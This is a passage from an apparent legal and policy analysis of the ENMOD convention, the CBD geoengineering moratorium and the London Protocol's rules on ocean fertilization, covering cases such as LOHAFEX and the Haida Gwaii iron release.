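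This clarified the existing ban and kept all its conditions. Herbicides are an old and simple technology, so some delegations concluded that the treaty must cover every technique, however simple. Others still regarded it as a treaty about exotic technologies that nobody had invented, with herbicides as an apparent exception. Canada's ambassador, Peggy Mason, pointed out that these two positions were hard to reconcile, but the conference did not resolve the disagreement.

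The parties have not met since their 1992 conference. Under Article VIII, a majority can ask for a conference. If ten years pass without one, the Secretary-General must ask all the parties for their views on holding one, and ten favourable replies are enough to convene it. The 1992 conference expected this enquiry to go out in 2002 if the parties had not met by then, according to UNODA. The Secretary-General sent it in March 2013, and fewer than ten parties replied in favour.

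ENMOD's members have not held a meeting of their own, where they could settle what the treaty covers, in more than thirty years. Vöneky suggests that environmental warfare may have come to seem less urgent than terrorism, cyberattacks, drones and autonomous weapons. Members of some other disarmament treaties avoid such gaps by holding reviews at fixed intervals.

### A "sleeping giant"?

In 2024 the legal scholar Jarose called ENMOD a "sleeping giant" and argued that it covers much more than most commentators assume. On this reading, which Murphy and Obregón Gieseken support, the treaty also prohibits "more prosaic methods such as burning, poisoning and physical shifting" if the damage is great enough.

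Commentators have often treated the list of earthquakes, tsunamis and other phenomena in the Understandings as a guide to what counts as an environmental modification technique. Martin had explained that the list contained only cases that would obviously exceed the threshold, so it cannot show where the definition ends. The narrower reading of the definition comes largely from a short 1982 commentary by the Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat. One writer cited Goldblat in 1989, a second cited the first in 1993, and a third cited the second in 2004.

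The wording of Article II fits the broader reading fairly well. It covers "any technique" and sets no minimum level of technology. River flow, plant growth and the spread of wildfire are all natural processes that people can manipulate with simple tools. The agreement on herbicides also supports this reading. The parties accepted that spraying a herbicide can be a prohibited technique, even though it kills plants directly instead of setting off a larger natural force that does the damage, as a bomb might set off an avalanche.

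The negotiating record also supports the view that the treaty covers more than advanced technology. In 1975 Canada gave the Geneva committee a paper on possible techniques that included burning vegetation on a large scale, causing avalanches and diverting rivers. Martin explained that bomb craters and vehicle exhaust were outside the ban because they were incidental, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had understood the treaty to cover only advanced technology. When South Korea joined in 1986, it declared its understanding that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers counted as an environmental modification technique, borrowing wording from the Soviet draft of 1974.

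But some of the record also supports the narrower view. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare" and to possibilities that scientific advances may open. The joint draft dropped the simple methods named in the Soviet draft, and the delegations that asked for more realistic examples did not get them. Martin's explanation of the list accounts for this, though Martin represented a government that had wanted a narrow treaty from the start.

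The broader reading is probably the better one for rivers, forests and crops, where an attacker deliberately changes something natural. It is harder to apply to oil wells, because if every deliberate fire counted as the manipulation of a natural process, those words in Article II would exclude very little. The broader reading is also not settled among the parties, given the disagreement in 1992.

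The destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in June 2023 may have violated ENMOD, to which Russia and Ukraine have both been parties since 1978. The dam was a human-made installation, like an oil well, but the released water did most of the damage, flooding several hundred square kilometres. If Russia destroyed the dam to cause the flood, which it denies, the case for a violation would be strong even under a fairly narrow reading of the convention. Yet Ukraine made no formal complaint under ENMOD. A complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

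### The herbicide dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Israel told UN peacekeepers in Lebanon that it would spray a "non-toxic chemical substance" near the border, and warned them to take shelter. Lebanese scientists later tested the soil around three border villages and found glyphosate, a common weedkiller, at concentrations far above what normal farming leaves. In June the Lebanese government complained to the Security Council and the Secretary-General, according to TerraDaily's *Lebanon complains to Security Council over alleged Israeli use of herbicide*.

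Similar reports came from Syria. The campaign group PAX estimated from satellite images and social media footage that spraying had affected a strip of Syrian border land almost 55 kilometres long, according to PRIF Blog's *The Use of Chemical Herbicides in Syria* (2026). In September a UN commission of inquiry said it would investigate.

Herbicides are the only simple technique that ENMOD's parties have agreed the treaty can cover, but it does not apply here because Israel never signed it and Lebanon and Syria never ratified it. Lebanon could therefore go to the Security Council as a UN member, but not as a party to ENMOD. The legal analysis on PRIF Blog relies mainly on the general laws of war and on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Israel has not ratified and which does not cover every use of herbicides.

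If all three states had been parties, the result would still have been uncertain. A strip 55 kilometres long would have to be more than five kilometres wide to cover 300 square kilometres. Syria might do better to argue that the spraying had ruined crops for a season or seriously harmed farmers' livelihoods. It would also have to show that Israel's purpose was hostile.

Iran is in a similar position to Lebanon. In October 2026, after military attacks on the country, its foreign minister called for a new international crime of ecocide, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Iran calls for international crime of ecocide*. Iran signed ENMOD almost fifty years ago but has never ratified it. In October 2024, Nigeria and the EU member states, most of which were already parties, pledged to consider joining ENMOD. The treaty still had 78 parties in 2026.

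### Solar geoengineering that harms a neighbour

Suppose a state that is party to ENMOD sprays reflective particles into the stratosphere to protect its people from extreme heat. The spraying weakens the monsoon over a neighbouring country, also a party, and the harvest there fails.

The spraying is an environmental modification technique, since it deliberately changes the atmosphere. A failed monsoon would also be widespread and severe, and it would damage another party, although scientists might struggle to prove that the spraying caused it. But Article I prohibits only "military or any other hostile use", and this government wanted to cool its own territory.

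Martin and Moore think the neighbour could plausibly call the programme hostile, especially if it went ahead despite specific and widespread objections, but they doubt the argument would succeed. Article I refers to techniques used "as the means" of destruction, damage or injury, which suggests the state must intend the harm. Here the harm is a side effect of cooling, and it is unclear whether even reckless or wilful disregard for the neighbour would be enough. Article III also says the treaty shall not hinder peaceful use.

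Vöneky puts less weight on intent to harm, reading the treaty as requiring only that the manipulation be deliberate. In Vöneky's view, solar geoengineering falls within the treaty and is prohibited unless its purpose is peaceful. The two readings would lead to different conclusions if a state used the technique with hostile intent and caused more damage than it expected. Under both, a programme really meant to limit warming does not breach Article I, even if the harm is enormous. This would probably be true even if an air force flew the aircraft, since Vöneky takes "military or any other hostile use" to mean use that is not peaceful.

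The purpose could change, however. If the government discovered the effect on the monsoon and then threatened to keep spraying unless its neighbour gave up disputed territory, the spraying would start to look like a weapon. The neighbour would need evidence of that purpose, which might exist only in the other government's private records.

ENMOD could still be of some use when a programme is peaceful. Martin and Moore think a worried state might use the treaty's consultation duties to slow the programme down. The state would have to seek compensation outside the treaty, probably under the general rule of international law that states must take appropriate measures to prevent significant environmental harm to other countries. That rule applies whether or not the purpose is peaceful.

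## Ocean fertilization: the 2008 decision, two contested projects and the London Protocol

In 2008, after companies announced plans to profit from ocean fertilization, governments acted together for the first time against a peaceful climate intervention, which ENMOD does not ban.

The companies planned to spread iron in a part of the ocean that lacked it, estimate how much carbon dioxide the resulting plankton carried into deep water, and sell that amount as carbon credits. The best known was Planktos, a Californian firm that Mongabay's *Iron fertilization of oceans less effective in sequestering carbon than previously estimated* (2009) mentions as a forerunner of later experiments. In 2007 Planktos said it would spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over roughly 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, west of the Galápagos Islands.

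The credits depended on how much carbon would stay out of the air, which nobody could reliably estimate. Mongabay quoted Gary Fones of the University of Portsmouth as saying of the sinking carbon, "the question is how much and for how long?" The buyer would have paid for very little if most of the carbon returned to the air within a few years.

In mid-2007 the scientific advisers to the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, the two global treaties on dumping at sea, warned that too little was known to justify large-scale fertilization. The treaties' members endorsed the warning that November. Planktos, whose project had caused most of the alarm, gave up its expedition in February 2008, three months before the CBD's members met to discuss the subject. It said it could not raise the money and blamed its opponents.

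### The Bonn decision and its coastal limit

The CBD's ninth COP met in Bonn in May 2008, with Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, presiding. Some delegations wanted a moratorium on ocean fertilization. Others thought the matter belonged to the London treaties, whose members already had lawyers and scientists working on it. The compromise, part C of decision IX/16, urged governments to follow what the London Convention's members had decided and set out its own ban without using the word "moratorium".

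The parties adopted the decision by consensus, according to a 2024 ETC Group briefing that reproduces its main paragraph. That paragraph "requests Parties and urges other Governments" to ensure that ocean fertilization does not take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism". The decision does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

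The same sentence makes an exception for "small scale scientific research studies within coastal waters". Such studies must be justified by a need for specific data, thoroughly assessed beforehand for their effects on the sea, and strictly controlled. Nobody may use them to generate or sell carbon offsets, or for any other commercial purpose, a condition aimed at companies like Planktos. The decision gives no figure for "small scale" and does not define "coastal waters", which could mean the 12 nautical miles of a country's territorial sea or something much wider.

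In June 2008, soon after the decision, an expert group of UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission called the coastal limit arbitrary and counterproductive, because the most useful experiments had taken place in the open ocean.

Rivers and windblown dust supply iron to many coastal waters, so adding more there may have little effect. The large regions with plenty of other nutrients but few plankton are in the subarctic Pacific, the equatorial Pacific and most of the Southern Ocean, according to *Stable Composition of the Nano- and Picoplankton Community* (Thiele, Wolf and colleagues, 2014). Scientists had already carried out about a dozen experiments in such waters. Coastal water is also often too shallow for experiments to show whether carbon sinks far enough to stay out of the air for long, which climate policymakers would need to know.

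The size of the patch causes a similar difficulty. Currents stretch a fertilized patch and mix it with the surrounding water, so a very small one may disappear before the plankton have finished growing and dying. An experiment that tracks the carbon needs a patch large enough to last several weeks.

The coastal limit did make experiments easier to supervise. A government has clear authority over the waters near its shore and can inspect what happens there, while on the high seas it has authority mainly over ships that fly its flag. This may have reassured delegates who worried that companies would describe their operations as research. But the limit also directed experiments towards the waters where most people fish, and away from the places where experiments could supply the "adequate scientific basis" that the same decision required.

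### LOHAFEX

The first serious test of the decision came within eight months and involved Germany, which had hosted the Bonn meeting. On 7 January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for the South Atlantic with 48 scientists on board, 30 of them from India, according to Innovations Report's *LOHAFEX* (2009). LOHAFEX was an iron fertilization experiment, named partly after *loha*, the Hindi word for iron. Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute ran it with India's National Institute of Oceanography, which paid half the costs.

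While the ship was at sea, Gabriel's ministry asked the research ministry, which funded the institute, to stop the experiment, arguing that the plan broke the moratorium Gabriel had helped to negotiate. The research ministry suspended the fertilization, and both ministries commissioned reviews. Meanwhile, the ship carried on to the study area and searched for a suitable patch of water.

On 26 January the research ministry let the experiment proceed. According to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted* (2009), the reviews found that the experiment violated neither environmental standards nor "the international law in force". The institute's director, Karin Lochte, said there remained "a political conflict that we as a research institute cannot solve". The institute had an interest in this outcome, and the research ministry, not the environment ministry,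 made the decision.

The site was at 48 degrees south, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest island and in water 3,800 metres deep, so it was not coastal in the ordinary sense. But the Bonn decision was not binding, so ignoring its coastal limit did not break the law. In October 2008, the members of the London treaties had also passed a resolution that allowed legitimate research into ocean fertilization without confining it to the coast. Germany belonged to both bodies and could cite the more permissive resolution.

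The two sides also disagreed about what the experiment was for. Lochte denied that the institute was testing ocean fertilization as a way to remove carbon dioxide, and said its questions were purely scientific. In the same statement, she said only independent studies like this one could help politicians decide whether fertilization was a useful way to protect the climate. Thiele and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, later wrote that the purpose was to quantify the bloom's export of carbon from the surface and the role of microbes. These descriptions are compatible, because measuring sinking carbon serves ocean science and climate engineering equally well. A rule that depends on an experiment's purpose is therefore hard to apply to this kind of work.

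The crew began spreading iron the next day. They had chosen an eddy, a rotating mass of water covering about 10,000 square kilometres, because its closed core would hold the fertilized patch together. The ship spiralled outward from a drifting buoy, releasing dissolved iron sulphate into the top 15 metres of the sea. The patch covered 300 square kilometres, which is close to ENMOD's measure of "widespread", although the CBD's exception was for "small scale" studies.

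Reports differ on the quantity of iron. The Alfred Wegener Institute's summary of the results, *Lohafex provides new insights on plankton ecology* (2009), gives six tonnes of dissolved iron, the same figure as in the plan announced before the cruise. Thiele and colleagues report two doses, on 27 January and 14 February, each of ten tonnes of iron sulphate containing two tonnes of iron. Their total of four tonnes is probably right, because it fits the 20 tonnes of iron sulphate that the press reported at the time. Four tonnes is about 13 kilograms of iron per square kilometre.

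The iron doubled the plankton's biomass within two weeks, but small crustaceans called copepods then ate the new growth about as fast as it appeared. The second dose had no further effect, which indicated that the plankton already had all the iron they could use. After 39 days of observation, only a modest amount of carbon had sunk out of the surface layer, and the sea had taken up little extra carbon dioxide from the air.

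The explanation was a shortage of another nutrient, silicic acid. Earlier experiments had produced large blooms of diatoms, algae that use silicic acid to build glassy shells, which protect them from grazers and help them sink after they die. In this part of the ocean, natural blooms had already used up the supply. The Alfred Wegener Institute concluded that adding iron would not remove significant amounts of carbon dioxide across the northern half of the Southern Ocean, where silicic acid is generally scarce.

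This was useful evidence against a commercial scheme, and it came from an experiment that the coastal limit would have ruled out. But it did not show whether fertilization would work in other waters. The same institute had fertilized a different eddy in 2004, before any moratorium, and the Alfred Wegener Institute's *Current study in the scientific journal Nature* (2012) reports that much of the carbon from that bloom sank to the deep sea floor. Whether fertilization works seems to depend on where and when someone tries it, so one disappointing result and one promising result are weak grounds for either lifting a ban or making it permanent.

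### The release off Haida Gwaii

The next large release came in July 2012, from a chartered fishing boat rather than a scientific cruise. The boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds, mostly iron sulphate, in the Pacific some 300 kilometres or more west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off the coast of British Columbia. This was about five times as much material as LOHAFEX had used.

The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, owned by the village of Old Massett, organized the release. Villagers had voted to put about 2.5 million Canadian dollars into it. Its chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos five years earlier.

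The company gave two reasons for the project. It wanted to restore the salmon that the village depended on, which had become scarce. In 2008 a volcano in the Aleutian Islands had scattered iron-rich ash over the North Pacific and set off a large bloom, and in 2010 an unusually large number of sockeye salmon returned to the Fraser River. George thought the ash had fed the young fish and that iron from a boat could do the same. The company also hoped to repay the village by selling carbon credits.

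Satellite images showed a bloom that the company's supporters put at up to 10,000 square kilometres. Satellites detect the colour of plankton near the surface, so the images could not show whether the plankton's carbon reached the deep sea. Supporters also pointed to very large catches of pink salmon in 2013, but salmon numbers vary widely from year to year for many reasons. With one release and no comparable untreated area, nobody could tell how much of the increase, if any, came from the iron.

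The release became widely known in October 2012, when the *Guardian* reported it after ETC Group had drawn attention to it. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the Haida people as a whole, said it had no part in the project. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, told Parliament that his department had not approved the release and was investigating. In March 2013 federal officers searched the company's Vancouver offices. The company challenged the search in court, and that spring it dismissed George. No prosecution is known to have followed.

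The release failed nearly every condition in the Bonn decision. The site was far from the coast, the company planned to sell credits, and no government had assessed the risks in advance. But a COP decision is addressed to governments, so the company could not violate it. Canada had to rely on its own law, which requires a permit for disposing of material at sea. The company maintained that it was restoring a fishery, not disposing of anything.

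That defence raised a question that the members of the London treaties had been working on since 2007. In late 2012 they issued a statement of concern about the release, and a year later they adopted a rule that was binding, at least on paper.

### When is fertilizing the sea dumping?

The London Protocol's definition of dumping excludes the "placement" of matter for a purpose other than mere disposal, provided that the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Installing a scientific buoy, for example, is placement. Someone who spreads iron to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of the iron, so it is not obvious whether this is placement or dumping.

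The members first responded in October 2008 with a resolution stating that ocean fertilization falls within the scope of both treaties. They defined it as any activity intended mainly to stimulate the growth of plankton and other life at the base of the food web, except ordinary fish farming and the building of artificial reefs. The definition applies whether the extra plankton is meant to absorb carbon or to feed salmon.

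According to Columbia Law School, the resolution then treated fertilization for "legitimate scientific research" as placement, which is allowed. Under the resolution, any other fertilization was contrary to the treaties' aims, could not count as placement and should not go ahead. This solved the problem of the coastal limit, because legitimate research could take place anywhere. But like the Bonn decision, the resolution was not binding, and it did not yet explain how to recognise legitimate research.

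A working group began work on the assessment framework in February 2009, while *Polarstern* was still at sea. It based its method on an existing procedure for assessing carbon dioxide storage under the seabed, according to *First meeting of the intersessional technical working group on Ocean fertilization*, a catalogue record from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that serves the two treaties. The treaties' members adopted the finished framework in October 2010.

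A government that receives a proposal first decides whether the project is ocean fertilization and whether it has the proper scientific attributes. The project should be designed to answer questions that would add to knowledge, outside scientists should review it, and the researchers should commit to publishing the results. Economic interests must not influence the design, conduct or outcome, and nobody should make money directly from the experiment.

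A project that passes goes on to an environmental assessment. The applicant describes the site, how much material will go into the water, where it will travel, and what it could do to marine life. The government weighs these effects and considers how to reduce them, including through monitoring and a plan for stopping if something goes wrong. It should consult other countries that the project might affect. It may accept the project as legitimate research only if it is satisfied on all these points. Experiments of any size must go through this process, and none is excluded for its size alone.

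LOHAFEX would probably have passed the scientific part of this test, since it had a clear question, a public research institute behind it and published results. The Haida Gwaii release would have failed on the sale of credits alone. A harder case would be a start-up that runs a careful experiment with university scientists, publishes everything, and hopes to sell credits years later if the method works. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued at their 2025 meeting, the members said they were still discussing how to interpret the rule on economic gain.

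### The 2013 amendment

The framework was still voluntary, so on 18 October 2013 the members of the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make it binding and extend it beyond iron. The amendment has three main parts.

The new Article 6bis forbids parties to allow the placement of matter into the sea "for marine geoengineering activities listed in annex 4", unless the listing allows permits for the activity. Annex 4 lists only ocean fertilization, which governments may permit for research but not for deployment. Before issuing a permit, a government must apply Annex 5, a general version of the 2010 framework.

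The amendment restricts only the marine geoengineering activities listed in Annex 4, whereas the Protocol's older list of wastes names what may be dumped and everything else is forbidden. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), on marine carbon dioxide removal, explains that the definition of marine geoengineering is broad but the amendment covers only the activities in the annex. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes Annex 4 as a "positive list" of authorized methods and the amendment as a ban on all marine geoengineering outside it, but the wording of Article 6bis does not support this. A company that sinks seaweed to store carbon would not breach the article, though it might still have to show that it was not dumping.

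The definition of marine geoengineering borrows wording from ENMOD. It covers deliberate interventions in the sea "to manipulate natural processes" that could have deleterious effects, "especially where those effects may be widespread, long-lasting or severe". In ENMOD, those last words set a threshold, but the word "especially" means that a technique with the potential for lesser harm can also qualify. ENMOD's definitions of the three terms do not apply here. Because the marine geoengineering definition mentions climate change as only one possible purpose, it could also cover a project to increase fish stocks.

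This arrangement is more precise than the Bonn decision and easier to keep up to date. Members can examine one technique at a time and write a separate rule for each. It is also slower, because a new method stays outside the amendment's ban until members have studied it, agreed on a definition and voted to list it.

### Nine acceptances

The amendment is not in force. The Protocol's parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, but it enters into force 60 days after two-thirds of all parties have formally accepted it, and only for those parties. Others can accept it later. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, a treaty database entry on an earlier amendment, sets out this procedure.

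The Protocol has about 55 parties, so the amendment needs roughly 37 acceptances to take effect. The United Kingdom was the first to accept it, in 2016. By 2025 the IMO listed nine acceptances, from Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada had not accepted it, despite the events off Haida Gwaii. At that rate the amendment would not take effect for decades.

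In 2024 the members set up a group to speed up ratification, and in 2025 they agreed on a work plan for it. They could also let states apply the geoengineering amendment provisionally before enough parties have accepted it, as they did in 2019 for an amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. The IMO's timeline of decisions shows no such step for the geoengineering amendment.

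Even if it were in force, the amendment would leave a large gap because it could not bind the United States, which belongs to the 1972 Convention but not to the Protocol. In its 2024 briefing, ETC Group counted more than 40 companies carrying out or promoting marine geoengineering projects, most of them based in the United States, and said that at least half were already selling carbon credits. The group campaigns against these projects, and its count includes methods that many people would not call geoengineering. But the Protocol's members also raised concerns about commercial projects in their 2025 statement.

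Most of the new projects do not use iron. In 2022 the members of the London treaties chose four other groups of techniques to examine first. Two are meant to remove carbon dioxide: adding alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more of the gas, and growing or collecting seaweed and other plant matter and sinking it. The other two are forms of solar geoengineering: brightening clouds over the sea with fine salt particles, and covering the water with reflective bubbles or other materials. In 2023 the members said that all four could have harmful effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

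The members have not listed any of these techniques. At the 2025 meeting, they discussed draft assessment frameworks for raising seawater alkalinity, sinking biomass and making the sea surface more reflective. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025), a report by the carbon capture research organisation IEAGHG, covers the proposals to list these three. Cloud brightening was still under consideration. The members asked a working group to draft suitable rules for each technique and report back in October 2026.

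The CBD's ban remains in place. In 2010 its members extended the moratorium to all climate geoengineering in paragraph 8(w). In the next paragraph, they told governments to keep dealing with ocean fertilization under the Bonn decision and acknowledged the work of the London treaties, as the CBD's own page records. The two systems therefore treat open-ocean experiments differently, and no body is responsible for reconciling them. The Bonn decision allows research only in coastal waters, while the London framework allows it anywhere after an assessment.

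The IMO writes that the amendment, once in force, will create a "global, transparent and effective regulatory and control mechanism", which is almost exactly what the Bonn decision requires before fertilization can go ahead. If enough states accept the amendment, supporters of ocean fertilization could argue that one of the decision's two conditions has been met, although the amendment would still forbid fertilization for anything other than research.

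At a press conference during the UN climate talks in November 2026, the entrepreneur Peter Fiekowsky presented plans for an ocean study in 2027 and a pathway under the London Protocol for carbon removal "beyond research", according to Climate Emergency Forum's *Climate Restoration* (2026). Ten days earlier, HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition of groups opposed to geoengineering, had asked governments at the same talks to uphold the CBD moratorium and keep credits for marine carbon removal out of the Paris Agreement's carbon markets.

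## The 2010 decision on all climate geoengineering

The Bonn decision of 2008 covered one technique. In October 2010, at the tenth COP in Nagoya, Japan, the CBD's members extended the ban to every kind of climate geoengineering, including methods that existed only in computer models. The new ban is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33 on biodiversity and climate change.

### From Nairobi to Nagoya

The CBD's scientific advisory body discussed a wider ban in Nairobi in May 2010 and sent a draft to the COP. Twelve days after the COP adopted the decision, the campaign organisation ETC Group published its own account, *The Geoengineering Moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2010). ETC Group reported that geoengineering was on the Nagoya agenda under three items: new and emerging issues, marine and coastal biodiversity, and climate change. No government spoke against the ocean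 fertilization ban when it came up. ETC Group thought the poor results of LOHAFEX, the German-Indian iron experiment of 2009, had strengthened support for it.

ETC Group had campaigned for the broader ban, so this is a participant's account. It does not identify the governments that proposed or resisted paragraph 8(w), and Bolivia is the only state whose position on the wording it describes. Governments that wanted a plain prohibition did not need the paragraph's exception for small experiments or its exclusion for carbon capture from fossil fuels. Both were probably concessions to resisting governments that had research programmes or fossil fuel industries to protect.

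The campaigners had a model in the COP's 2000 decision on "Terminator" seeds, which come from crops genetically modified so that farmers cannot grow a new crop from the harvest. Because reliable data were lacking, the COP recommended that governments not approve field tests until scientific data could justify them. The COP followed the same pattern in 2008 and 2010, when it cited a gap in knowledge, invoked precaution, and banned the activity until somebody filled the gap. ETC Group had promoted all three decisions.

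Proposals for moratoria on genetically modified trees and fish failed for lack of consensus, although ETC Group says most governments supported them. Companies were already developing those products, whereas in 2010 few companies or governments had invested much in climate geoengineering. That may be why none of them thought a geoengineering ban worth blocking. The United States, where much of the research took place, could not block it because it was not a party to the treaty.

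ETC Group considered moratoria a stopgap. It wanted a new treaty under which a UN body would assess technologies before they reached the market. It asked governments to open negotiations in 2012, but they did not.

### What the paragraph asks of governments

Paragraph 8(w), which is only part of a sentence, runs to more than 140 words. The Austrian chair of the working group admitted that the result was not poetry. Governments are supposed to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering takes place, but about 45 words separate the verb "Ensure" from that clause.

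"Ensure" is a strong verb, but it comes under the opening line of paragraph 8, which only invites governments to consider the guidance that follows. The 2008 Bonn decision had requested and urged. The members therefore banned much more in 2010 than in 2008, but asked for it less firmly. ETC Group's account obscures this difference by reprinting the Bonn decision with its opening verbs but starting the 2010 text at "Ensure". It also describes the members as "unanimously urging themselves" to prohibit geoengineering.

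The paragraph covers activities "that may affect biodiversity". This phrase ties the ban to the CBD's subject, since the treaty has no general authority over the climate, but it does little to narrow the ban. Any programme large enough to cool the planet would change light, temperature and rainfall for most living things, and "may" means that nobody has to prove an effect before the ban applies.

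The effect does not have to be harmful either. In *Climate-related geoengineering* (2015), the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that effective geoengineering would be expected to reduce the harm climate change does to biodiversity, but that some methods would themselves cause biodiversity loss, for example by taking up land. Either effect would bring a project under the paragraph.

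### When the ban would end

The members made the ban depend on the lack of a global control mechanism and the lack of an adequate scientific basis, but they did not make clear how the two conditions relate. The Bonn decision requires both the mechanism and the scientific basis before fertilization can go ahead. In paragraph 8(w), the mechanism moves to the front of the sentence, so that governments are to ensure, "in the absence of" such mechanisms, that no geoengineering takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis".

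Suppose governments set up a global licensing body for solar geoengineering while scientists still could not predict its effect on the monsoon. On one reading, the paragraph would stop applying because the required mechanism would then exist, and the new body would decide what to allow. On the other, the ban would continue until the science improved. ETC Group holds that all the conditions must be met before the ban ends, and the instruction to act "in line and consistent with" the Bonn decision supports this. But the grammar also allows the first reading, which a government that wanted to proceed could use in its defense.

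No government has had to choose, because the mechanism does not exist and the CBD's members did not commit to building it. In the same decision, they asked the secretariat to study the gaps in existing rules, while bearing in mind that the CBD might not be the best place to fill them. Two years later, the members noted that they had no common understanding of where to place a mechanism, as the Convention on Biological Diversity records. They said it might be most necessary for activities that could cause significant harm across borders and for those in the atmosphere or outside any country's territory, and solar geoengineering fits both descriptions.

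The paragraph also does not specify who decides whether the scientific basis is adequate. The COP could decide by consensus, which would let any one party keep the ban in place. But because the guidance applies "according to national circumstances and priorities", a government could claim the right to judge for itself.

Some researchers think nobody could ever meet this condition safely. In November 2026 an international group of legal, social and natural scientists argued that any experiment able to show the effects of solar geoengineering would impose the risks it was meant to assess. They concluded that precaution requires states to give up development, outdoor experiments and deployment, while leaving ordinary climate research unrestricted, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The group, which included Aarti Gupta, lead author of the 2024 review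 of treaties as models for a ban, was partly answering a working paper the UN Environment Programme had published in May. That paper found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but described continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent.

If the researchers are right, paragraph 8(w) is a permanent ban on solar geoengineering, although the treaty's members wrote it as a moratorium. Their argument is strongest for effects on regional rainfall and weaker for narrower questions, such as how particles clump together after an aircraft releases them. A small release might help answer those narrower questions, but the answers would be far from a sufficient basis for deployment.

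The last condition is "appropriate consideration" of the risks to the environment and of social, economic and cultural impacts. This is broader than the Bonn decision, which mentioned only associated risks. However, it only requires governments to consider the impacts and does not limit how bad they may be.

### The exception for small studies

Paragraph 8(w) allows research if it is small in scale, takes place "in a controlled setting", is needed to gather specific data, and follows a thorough assessment of its possible environmental effects. The research must also comply with Article 3 of the CBD, which makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment beyond their borders. The phrase "controlled setting" replaced the Bonn decision's "coastal waters", which would have made no sense as a limit on experiments in the air.

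There is no agreed definition of a controlled setting. The narrowest interpretation is a laboratory. ETC Group came close to this in 2010, arguing that the exception would allow computer modelling but that "virtually no open field trials" could meet all the conditions. But computer modelling and most laboratory work cannot affect biodiversity, so they need no exception from a ban on activities that may affect it. The requirement to assess environmental effects beforehand also makes more sense for outdoor studies.

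A broader interpretation would include outdoor experiments in which the researchers control how much material they release and where, and can stop the release. This fits the wording better, but it leaves much to the judgment of the government that approves the experiment. A balloon that releases a kilogram of particles might qualify, but a test over a whole region would not, because it would be neither small nor controlled.

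The definition of geoengineering covers only interventions "on a large scale", so a scientist could argue that a small experiment is not geoengineering and need not meet any of the conditions. But that reading would make the research exception redundant. Negotiators presumably wrote conditions for small studies because they thought the ban would otherwise apply to those studies.

The exception also omits the Bonn decision's rule against using experiments to sell carbon offsets or for other commercial purposes. A lawyer could argue that the rule still applies because the exception refers to the Bonn decision, but the 2010 text does not make this explicit, and the Bonn rule was written for ocean fertilization studies.

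### The footnote that defines geoengineering

A footnote to paragraph 8(w) defines geoengineering to include any technology that may affect biodiversity and that deliberately, on a large scale, reduces "solar insolation" or increases the amount of carbon taken from the atmosphere and stored. Solar insolation is the solar energy that reaches a given area in a given hour. The members adopted this as a working definition until they could agree on a more precise one, and they still haven't.

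Spraying particles into the stratosphere clearly reduces insolation, the sunlight that reaches the surface. Two other large-scale methods meant to cool the planet may not count as reducing it, so a literal reader could place them outside the ban. Making the sea surface more reflective sends sunlight back only after it has reached the water. Thinning high, wispy clouds would let more heat escape into space, but it might also let in more sunlight.

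The part about carbon has the opposite problem, because it covers methods that many governments regard as ordinary climate policy. Planting forests across millions of hectares deliberately stores carbon from the air on a large scale and affects biodiversity. So does bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which a power station burns crops or wood, captures the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground. In its 2015 note, the secretariat reported that about 90 per cent of the emission paths in the lowest-warming scenario then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, included some form of carbon removal. The secretariat also said that bioenergy on that scale would probably harm biodiversity by changing how land is used.

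Read literally, the footnote was a request for governments to hold back from methods that most plans for staying below two degrees depended on. Governments have generally avoided this conclusion by not calling those methods geoengineering. The secretariat acknowledged that people disagreed about the label, and added that small interventions, such as local tree planting or white roofs, do not normally count as geoengineering.

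The definition in the footnote expressly excludes one carbon technology, the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere, as at a coal-fired power station. The reason is partly logical, since nobody has to remove gas that was never released, but the exclusion also protected a technology that several fossil fuel producers were promoting. Because it mentions only fossil fuels, it does not cover bioenergy or machines that take carbon dioxide out of the open air. Bolivia had a comment added saying that the exclusion was not an endorsement of carbon capture.

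Paragraph 8(w) does not mention cloud seeding. ETC Group read the ban as not covering it, and a state that seeds clouds for rain is neither trying to dim the sun nor storing carbon. Peaceful weather modification therefore generally falls outside both ENMOD and paragraph 8(w).

### Moratorium or guidance?

ETC Group conceded that the word "moratorium" does not appear in the decision, but argued that the members had adopted one in practice. Its case was mainly political. The CBD then had 193 parties, and 110 states had sent ministers to Nagoya. Governments that help to form a consensus usually try not to break it, because doing so damages their credibility. Only another consensus could remove the paragraph. ETC Group accepted that the CBD could not enforce the ban, but pointed out that this is true of most international agreements.

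Many lawyers reply that the paragraph is non-binding guidance, and its wording supports them. A government that considers the guidance and decides against it because of its national circumstances has done what paragraph 8 invites it to do. The secretariat called the paragraph "guidance" in 2015. Its 2012 legal study had taken a middle position, that the language was not binding but the decision mattered because so many states had agreed to it.

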